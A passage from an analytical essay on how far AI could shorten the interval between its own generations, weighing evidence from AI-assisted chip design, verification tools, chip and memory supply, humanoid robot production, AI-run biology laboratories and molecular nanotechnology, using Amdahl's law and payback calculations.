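In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their test with changes that addressed these objections. They started from the pretrained model that Google had released, used about ten times as many processes as before, doubled the length of training and added designs for more modern chips. Human experts still produced better layouts than AlphaChip. So did simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that tries random changes and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid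 getting stuck. It also needed far less computing power than AlphaChip. The score that AlphaChip tries to improve was a poor guide to the finished chip, especially to whether signals would arrive on time.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the Nature results by outsiders. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for benchmarks and did not get them. Researchers in this field still treat human layouts as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), for example, tries to learn good placement from the work of experts.

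AlphaChip may work better on Google's private designs than on public ones. Google's repeated use of it is good evidence that its layouts are good enough for real chips, but not that they beat the best alternative. In any case, placement is a small part of the schedule. If AlphaChip reduced three weeks of work to a few hours, a two-year chip generation would be about 3% shorter. The saving would be larger if engineers had to repeat placement many times as the design changed.

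### Circuits, kernels and verification

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, has improved chips and the software that runs on them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it found unnecessary bits in a highly optimised arithmetic circuit, and engineers put the simpler version into an upcoming TPU after checking that it still gave correct results. It also made one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that do most of a model's calculations, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It sped up a kernel for the attention step in transformers by up to 32.5%. A program it wrote to assign work to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

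The software changes work on chips Google already owns, so they can help train the next model within days, but the circuit helps only after tape-out, manufacturing and installation. A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) still described TPUs with an AlphaEvolve circuit as the "next generation". By then, engineers were using the system regularly in TPU design. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that used to take people months. Google DeepMind has not published how much faster or cheaper these changes make a whole chip.

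AI may save more time in verification, where a mistake that engineers miss can delay a chip by months. In June 2026 Cadence, one of the three main makers of chip-design software, announced an AI agent that it said could cut a typical five-week round of verification at Nvidia to less than a day (Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026)). If a design needed six such rounds in a row, the agent would save almost seven months.

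Earlier trials showed smaller gains. The chip company Altera said that verification took about a tenth as much work on some blocks, and the AI chip designer Tenstorrent found that one kind of verification was up to four times as fast, according to ETN's *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*. Synopsys plans to make its own seven agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

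No independent source has confirmed these gains. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) points out that all the figures come from the vendors or their customers, who measure different things against different starting points. The agents also depend on older software to check their proposals, and Synopsys says human engineers "will and must always be in the loop". Faster verification may not bring chips out sooner. Cadence says customers want to attempt more ambitious designs, which would use up some of the time saved.

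### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a chip generation takes two years, half of it for design, and AI makes design ten times faster. Design falls from 12 months to 1.2, but manufacturing and installation still take 12, so the generation takes 13.2 months. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

new time = old time × [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

Here f is the share of the time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. As s grows, f ÷ s approaches zero, and the new time approaches the part that AI did not speed up. For a two-year generation, the results in months are:

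| Speed-up in design | Design takes a quarter of the time | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| 10 times | 18.6 | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 times | 18.1 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Unlimited | 18 | 12 | 6 |

If design originally took half of each chip generation, a second tenfold speed-up in design would save only about a month. Solomonoff's premise that a larger research community always makes the cost of computing fall faster would fail once further speed-ups saved so little time. AI labour could still improve the chips in each generation after it could no longer shorten the generations much.

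The rule applies to steps that follow one another, but a company can start designing a new chip before the last one is ready. Google must have done this, since it taped out a TPU every 13 months although each took at least 19 months to reach the public. Overlapping the work gives customers new chips more often, but it doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because an AI model that needs the new chips can't help design anything until they have been manufactured.

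### New factories and new printing machines

An existing factory can often start making a new chip design without delay, as Forethought points out. Making more chips than the factory can produce requires another factory, which takes years to build. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021, and high-volume production started there in late 2024. AI could speed up the planning, but much of the time is spent on construction and on installing and adjusting machines, and speeding up that work would also require robots.

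Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, has changed even more slowly. Researchers in Japan demonstrated the basis of the newest method, extreme ultraviolet lithography, in the mid-1980s. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the method for mass production around 2019. Many of the intervening years went into developing light sources, mirrors and materials that worked reliably in a real machine.

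Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a company developing a new way to print chips, used the AI system AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. Better simulations could prevent some failed prototypes, but engineers would still have to build a machine, install it in a factory and get it to work there.

These slow inventions will matter more as designers use up the easier gains. Forethought expects only about a hundredfold improvement from the present kind of chip. A further 10,000-fold improvement would come from approaching the minimum energy that ordinary computing physically requires.

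Forethought thinks rapid software progress could shorten even the longest delays, and doesn't rule out chip production doubling within days. It notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. But a fly's brain can't run many different programs, and a factory for general-purpose chips may be much harder to copy. The example shows that physics allows one kind of computer to be copied quickly, but gives little idea of how to build such a factory.

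### Money and shortages

AI can also increase the supply of chips without doing any research. A company with a better model earns more money, buys more chips, and uses them to train an even better model. Companies can speed this up by borrowing or spending profits from their other businesses before the revenue arrives. If factories have spare capacity, this money can produce working chips in about a year. Otherwise, companies can only outbid other customers or wait for new factories.

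In September 2026 the stockbroker KB Securities said the largest cloud companies planned to spend $1.3 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. It expected memory chips to take 57% of AI infrastructure spending, up from 40%, according to Kim, in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else will rise by only about 15%, from roughly $490 billion to $560 billion. Much of the extra money would then go on memory, and if its price rises sharply, computing power will grow a good deal more slowly than spending. (KB Securities was also recommending shares in memory makers at the time.)

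The shortage is worst in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, reported that analysts expect manufacturers to meet only about 60% of demand for it by the end of 2027, and that most new factories will not open before 2027 or 2028. The next version of this memory, HBM4, needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for the memory in phones and computers. Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, reported that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and was already raising costs for phone and laptop makers.

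AI companies can get more memory for a while by taking it from other buyers, but eventually manufacturers have to build more factories. They have reason to be careful, because a factory they order during a shortage may open when there is too much memory. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of possible overcapacity later.

Packaging is another limit. AI chips often use CoWoS, TSMC's method for mounting processors and memory side by side on a shared base. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that capacity for CoWoS and for TSMC's most advanced manufacturing was still tight in July 2026, and that customers were turning to other suppliers. Extra processors are of little use until memory and packaging catch up, because a processor can't replace missing memory.

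Finished chips also need electricity. The largest AI data centres use as much power as a city, and new power lines and grid connections often take years. Developers can avoid part of this wait by installing gas turbines at the site, as xAI did in Memphis, but they then have to obtain the turbines, fuel and permits.

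## Robots and automated factories

Robots could relieve the shortages of chips, buildings and electricity if they could build factories and power plants. In this feedback loop, AI would control robots, the robots would build more robots and factories, and the factories would supply more chips for AI. The loop's generation time is how long a robot-run economy would take to reproduce all its equipment, including mines, buildings and power plants as well as robots.

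### The one-year estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for instance by telling a mechanic through an earpiece which part to check next. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. With AI doing all the thinking and no new physical technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
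3. Machines on a molecular scale build almost anything that physics allows, and could copy themselves within days or weeks.

The one-year figure is based on labour costs and existing production. If a robot earns back its price in a few months, a robot economy should be able to pay for many new robots each year. Existing factories show how much equipment a given amount of machinery can produce.

The estimate for molecular machines relies partly on living things, such as bacteria that can double in less than an hour. Like Forethought's fruit flies, these bacteria show only that fast copying is physically possible. They also feed on nutrients already around them, whereas a robot economy has to start from ore. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set.

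Adding more robots keeps the doubling time constant, and only better or cheaper robots would shorten it.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives a much shorter time for a single robot in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. The robot would do $5,040 worth of work a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

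Full-size industrial humanoids cost more than that in 2026. The Chinese company UBTECH earned 590 million yuan from 921 full-size robots in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is about 640,000 yuan (roughly $96,000) per robot, though the revenue may include software and support. The table shows how the payback time changes with this price and with less generous assumptions about the work.

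| Price of robot | Hours worked per week | Value of an hour's work | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 168 | $30 | 6 weeks |
| $96,000 | 168 | $30 | 19 weeks |
| $96,000 | 120 | $15 | about a year |
| $96,000 | 120 | $4 | nearly four years |

If a robot works at half the speed of a person, an hour of its work is worth $15 when it replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and $4 when the worker costs $8, which is closer to factory pay in China. Electricity, repairs and human helpers would lengthen the time the robot takes to pay for itself. Mass production should shorten it by lowering the robot's price. Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for its humanoid, Optimus.

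Even if a robot pays for itself in a few weeks, the number of robots may take longer to double. The owner can use the money to buy a second robot only if a factory has the spare capacity to make it. If every owner tries to buy another robot at once, somebody has to build more factories, along with the mines and power plants that supply them.

### Copying everything else

Binder estimates how long it would take to copy all of this. He uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

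A simplified example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose equipment worth $100 billion produces $80 billion of new equipment each year, while $10 billion of the old equipment wears out. If new equipment starts work immediately, the total value of equipment doubles in about a year. If new equipment takes a year to build and install, doubling takes about 20 months, and if it takes three years, doubling takes about 32 months.

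Robots and computer chips make up only a small part of what the economy has to copy. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate, so the price of a robot matters much less here than in the payback calculation. His result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's and does not depend on new inventions, but it assumes that the owners reinvest everything. If they reinvest half, doubling takes 20 months.

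The first doublings would also be slower, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machines that build them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

The most questionable assumption is that AI can do the work. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He accepts that current AI is far from this point. Even an AI that knew how an object should move would still need a robot hand that could move it thousands of times without breaking.

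### Robots in late 2026

The number of industrial robots has grown far more slowly than in these estimates. About 5 million were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double seven years before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, and the federation forecasts 806,000 for 2029. Most new robots do a narrow range of work. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of them handle materials or tend machines and 16% weld or solder.

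Production of humanoid robots has grown much faster, from a very small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), two Epoch AI researchers estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

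A Chinese industry body claimed that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*), while Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000 worldwide. Small robots may explain some of the gap. UBTECH says it sold 16,123 humanoids in that period, of which only 921 were full-size. Counterpoint credited another company, AgiBot, with 9,700 shipments, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. The two companies' figures add up to more than Counterpoint's world total, so Counterpoint cannot have counted all of UBTECH's robots.

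Few of these robots build anything. Growth in 2026 came mostly from shops, theme parks and public transport, while factory use was still largely experimental. In 2025, many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data, and carmakers were testing at most a few dozen robots per plant (The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

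### Robots that help make robots

UBTECH opened a factory in the Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 under the slogan of robots making robots. It can produce a robot every ten minutes, so it would need about 208 eight-hour days to make the 10,000 robots planned per year. But according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), several robots are at different stages of assembly at once, so the ten-minute interval doesn't show how long it takes to make one. Testing alone takes more than four hours per finished robot, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*.

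UBTECH uses its own robots to unstack, load and carry parts alongside human staff at a factory where it makes robots. The company has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do. If they did a tenth of it, the same staff could make about 11% more robots than it could without the robots' help.

Automating all the assembly of humanoid robots would save little. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At 2,000 working hours a year per worker, that is 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot, which would cost at most about $720 at $30 an hour. Making the motors, gears, chips and metals takes much more labour, so a robot population can reproduce itself only if robots work throughout the supply chain.

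### Learning physical work

Robot control has improved because developers can now train one model for many tasks instead of programming each movement. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that a model trained partly on text and images from the web succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, although it still made mistakes. Binder notes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, from which it is hard to tell how often a robot would fail in a factory.

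Humanoid robots have so far done only a narrow range of factory work. Over ten months in 2025, a humanoid called Figure 02 helped to make more than 30,000 cars at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, by positioning metal parts for welding. The work was useful, but it was a single task in a setting designed to be repetitive.

Tesla's difficulties show how much work remains. Fred Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) describes a report that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, but that their hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the AI couldn't apply its skills to new situations. Tesla began production on a larger line in October. Elon Musk, its chief executive, then delayed customer deliveries to late 2027, citing problems with the hands, durability and AI (Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus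 deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

Musk said that Tesla can train its driving software on data from millions of cars but has no such fleet of robots. The company therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks and supply data for the next version of the model (Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). If 10,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would collect almost 23 years of experience daily. More robots would produce more data, and more data would produce better robots, which is a small feedback loop. The loop's value depends on how varied the tasks are, because a million hours of sorting the same parts teaches a robot little about repairing a pump.

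Reliability also affects how fast robots could multiply. If a robot places 1,000 parts in a shift and succeeds 99% of the time, somebody has to step in ten times. Durability affects growth as well as repair costs, because if each robot makes one copy of itself a year but wears out after a year, the number of robots never grows.

### Parts, factories and permits

Specialised parts would limit a rapid expansion even if the robots worked well. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each if no other industry uses any. More complex hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

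Reducer suppliers can expand production because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and manufacturing details, and Chinese restrictions limit its supply of rare-earth magnets, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

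New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Converting a car plant is quicker. Tesla built its last Model S and Model X cars in early May 2026 and began making robots in the same space by late October (Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026)). It aims to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026)), so converting the plant and reaching full output would take about 20 months even if everything went to plan.

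Binder doesn't expect mining to stop an industrial explosion, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output and the economy could afford much costlier minerals. Mining could still delay it for years, since a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, much of it spent on surveys and permits. Energy is a larger cost than mining, and Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

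He also argues that regulation would only move the robots elsewhere, since any country that allowed them would become much richer. That may be right over decades, but over a few years the robots would have to go where the power lines, suppliers and ports already are, because building those elsewhere would take time.

### What wartime production shows

Industry has grown very quickly in emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused American and European production of artillery shells to go from almost no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months.

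These cases show that factories can expand much faster than in peacetime, even without AI. But the car plants that switched to weapons already had buildings, machine tools, suppliers and trained workers. A country can convert its existing plants only once, then it has to build new ones. Industries that started almost from nothing took longer. Synthetic rubber took four years to establish, despite enormous government funding. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its planned rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

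Robot makers could take over car plants and hire car workers, but they would still lack enough reducers and a dependable robotic hand. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be 200,000 a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

Those forecasts imply doubling times of roughly six months to a year, with people running the factories. So a yearly doubling of robot production in the late 2020s won't show that robots are reproducing themselves. Better evidence would be a fall in the human labour needed per robot across the whole supply chain while production kept growing.

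### When robots would shorten an AI generation

Robots can help the next AI model arrive sooner when training it requires new chips. Suppose a company needs a larger data centre for its next base model, and construction takes 18 months. If robots halved that time, the model could arrive nine months sooner. If the company already had enough chips installed, the robots would save no time on that model because they can't shorten the training run itself, though they might allow a later model to be larger.

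Automatic vehicles already carry wafers between machines in chip plants, so robots would save more time in building and equipping plants than in running them. Cutting construction from three years to one would bring new supply two years sooner, but the chips would still take months to process. Robots in automated laboratories could also speed up tests of new chip materials.

Most other robots would enlarge the economy without shortening the interval between AI generations. The owner of a warehouse robot might spend the money it earns on AI, but while memory and chip packaging are scarce, the extra spending would mostly raise their prices. The warehouse robot industry could double every year with almost no effect on AI development.

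The robot feedback loop matters most if the faster loops, in software and chip design, can't sustain accelerating progress by themselves. In a scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, they can't, and AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace while robots begin to expand chip production. Progress then accelerates until effective computing power doubles within months or less. The first doublings of factories would probably take several years, though, and even a one-year doubling would take longer than the seven-and-a-half-month AI development cycle in the earlier example.

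## Biotechnology and nanotechnology

AI already helps biologists design proteins and chemists look for new materials. To shorten the time between AI generations, either field must in turn contribute to AI development, for example through better chips, better learning methods or more capable researchers. Most of these possible contributions are either slow or hypothetical.

### The laboratory cycle

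Biologists who want a better protein go round a cycle of four steps. They design changes to the protein, build DNA that encodes each changed version, test how well the versions work, and learn from the results which changes to try next. For an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, the steps take roughly this long:

| Step | Usual time | What AI and robots can shorten |
|---|---|---|
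| Design | days of expert work, or hours of computing | almost all of it |
| Build | several days to a week | handling and queues, but not the growth of cells |
| Test | hours to days | handling, and the number of versions that need a test |
| Learn | days of expert work, or hours of computing | almost all of it |

Building takes longest because living cells have to copy the DNA and then make the protein. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic laboratory at the University of Illinois where joining the pieces of DNA takes half an hour. Bacteria then grow overnight on plates and a second night in liquid before the robots extract the DNA and move it into other bacteria that make the enzyme. A whole round takes up to seven days.

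In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that the bacterium E. coli divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. He suggests breeding faster bacteria or switching to a salt-marsh species that doubles in 9.4 minutes. If E. coli grew twice as fast, experiments might take a day or two less.

If design and analysis take people three weeks and the laboratory work takes one, AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the cycle from four weeks to one.

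### Results from AI-run laboratories

Singh and colleagues gave their system two enzymes to improve. One adds small chemical groups to molecules, and the other, a phytase, helps farm animals digest the phosphate in their feed. Two models, a language model trained on proteins and another statistical model, chose the first 180 versions of each enzyme. A third model, trained on the results, chose 90 more in each later round. The table compares the best activity in the quick screening test with that of the natural enzyme.

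| Round (one week each) | First enzyme | Phytase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 7.5 times |
| 3 | 4.3 times | 9 times |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 11.1 times |

After purification, the best versions were about 16 and 26 times as active as the natural enzymes. Each round took the same amount of time, but the gains got smaller, and the last round improved the screening results by only 19% and 23%. The gains shrank partly because the method added one mutation per round.

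AI also chose mutations better than a simple human strategy did. In the third round, the researchers tested 36 combinations built on the best pair of mutations so far, which is what a person would probably have tried. Only 4 of them clearly beat the best single mutation, compared with 74 of the model's 90 choices. Good choices reduce the number of rounds that bring no improvement, though each round takes just as long. However, the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the measurements, and the system works only for proteins whose quality a robot can measure quickly.

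In a larger experiment, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells, in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals. According to Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 designed almost 30,000 mixtures in six rounds. The cost fell from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield rose by 27%.

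The six rounds averaged a month each, although a reaction needed only about 20 hours. Between rounds, people reformulated the stock solutions, bought chemicals GPT-5 had proposed, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to some of these improvements, the internet, and the paper reporting the previous record. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

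A third project had much shorter rounds, of one or two days. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 improved a method for joining DNA and putting it into bacteria, while people did the bench work. Five rounds on the joining step, with 44 reactions in all, made it 2.6 times as efficient. A single round on the step that puts DNA into bacteria brought a 36-fold gain, mainly because GPT-5 suggested concentrating the bacteria first. Together, the two changes gave 79 times as many correct copies, so most of the improvement came from one simple idea and not from repeated feedback. When a robot later carried out one of the new methods, it got about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

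Such work can speed up biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that an automated laboratory runs thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, so the price of ingredients limits how many it can run. Cheaper ingredients allow more experiments, some of which can find still cheaper ingredients. *An AI-Native Biofoundry for Autonomous Enzyme Engineering* describes a similar case, in which an AI-run laboratory spent three rounds improving an enzyme for DNA sequencing machines. But this feedback has not yet had much effect on the price of making DNA, one of biology's basic materials. McCarty writes that the price fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, and has not fallen since 2020.

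### Weeks for a protein, years for a medicine

Pembrolizumab is an antibody, a protein that binds to a specific target, and doctors use it against many cancers. An AI system described in *BioLab* designed versions of it that, in laboratory tests, blocked the same target at 37–59% of the usual concentration. Finding out whether they help patients more than the original would require trials in people.

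Pembrolizumab went from its first human trial in 2011 to American approval in 2014, a process that typically takes about ten years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and find a drug candidate in about 18 months, and announced the candidate in February 2021. Results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients followed in late 2024, and the drug still needed larger trials.

Design can account for very little of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, so faster design would have saved at most two days.

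### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei nevertheless predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This period would start once there is what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. These copies would run the whole research process by controlling robots or telling people which experiments to do.

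Amodei's main argument is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few people tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries are also independent, so AI could pursue hundreds at once.

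He names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same problem.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need for consent slow down even good ideas.
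- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence can change these.

Because of these limits, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a minimum time. If a treatment needs five experiments in a row and each lasts two years, it takes ten years. Better planning might reduce the five experiments to three, and the time to six years. Running a thousand such projects side by side would produce far more treatments, but none would arrive in less than six years. AI can therefore add a great deal to each generation of medicine without making the time between generations very short.

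Amodei expects trials to get faster as drugs improve, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He estimates that a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish, and argues that regulators should have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months. But a smaller trial doesn't always end sooner. A drug against ageing has to show its effect over years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

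McCarty objects that the main bottlenecks in biology are physical and that AI lacks the data to reason its way past them. Biologists often can't predict whether E. coli will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

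Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) adds that human imperfections and existing laws will slow progress more than Amodei allows. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, some readers instead found the forecast too timid. They argued that AI would soon become much more capable than any person, and that robots could make experiments at least ten times faster even without nanotechnology. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks this will have little effect on other sciences once factors other than intelligence limit their progress.

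Robots can probably remove much of the waiting and handling, since each round of the Ginkgo project took a month but was built around a 20-hour reaction. They can't shorten the reaction itself or make a patient's disease progress faster. A tenfold speed-up across biology seems possible on this evidence, but it would need better substitutes for animal and human tests as well as better ideas.

### What biology gives back to computing

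Even if Amodei is right about medicine, a cure for cancer would not help a company train its next model. Biology can help computing in more direct ways, and at least one of them has worked.

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified picture of the brain. Around 1960, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual system that respond to edges at particular angles. Their findings inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's image-recognising network of 1980, and a descendant of that design won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. Neuroscience gave AI valuable help, but it took about fifty years to arrive. AI has since sped up neuroscience considerably, for instance by tracing the wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain for a map that a large collaboration published in 2024. The map has had no visible effect yet on leading AI models.

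Other engineers copy the brain in hardware. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on chips that compute only when a signal arrives. The design saves energy on some tasks, but companies still train their leading models on conventional processors. Switching would require new chips, software and training methods.

DNA can store data very densely, but writing it is slow and expensive. In *DNA Fountain enables a robust and efficient storage architecture* (2017), Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about two megabytes for $7,000. At that price, storing a one-terabyte model would cost about $3.5 billion. A much lower price would make DNA useful for archives, but it would not ease the shortage of memory for AI processors, because they need terabytes every second and reading DNA takes hours.

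Biology could also produce more capable researchers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined one method in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that, with an excellent genetic test, picking the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points on average, and the best of a hundred would add 18.8. Existing tests are far weaker, and in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the likely gain at about 2.5 points.

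Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. A child needs perhaps 25 years to become a researcher. In that time, an AI company that takes seven and a half months to develop each generation of AI would complete 40 generations.

They also considered a much faster version, in which scientists grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos, and repeat the selection many times in the laboratory. By 2025, scientists had made such eggs and sperm in mice but not in humans. This method could fit several generations of selection into a few years, but the resulting child would still have to grow up, so the loop could not take much less than two decades.

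The link closest to chipmaking is work by the biochemist David Baker's group, which has designed proteins that start the growth of crystals of zinc oxide, a semiconductor. McCarty describes this as a first step towards biologically designed processors. It is a very early step, because a processor needs billions of components in exact positions, and the proteins so far only start a crystal.

### Drexler's assemblers

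Molecular machines that build other machines would make nanotechnology's feedback to AI far stronger. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would place reactive molecules in exact positions to build almost any structure the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 such periods, there would be 2³⁶, or about 68 billion, assemblers. They would weigh a ton in less than a day, and more than the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of raw material first. Drexler included that condition, so the calculation describes only how fast the assemblers could multiply with unlimited supplies.

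Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, rejected the idea of machines that build things atom by atom in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). He calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. Copying the machine would solve this, since Drexler's 68 billion machines could do the same job in about two and a half hours. Smalley's more serious objections were about chemistry. He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, but its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

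The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers, because enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nobody could use such chemistry to make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler said he meant a dry factory, where machines bring molecules together in the right position and assemble small parts into larger ones. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the desired way, because the surrounding atoms also have to guide the reaction.

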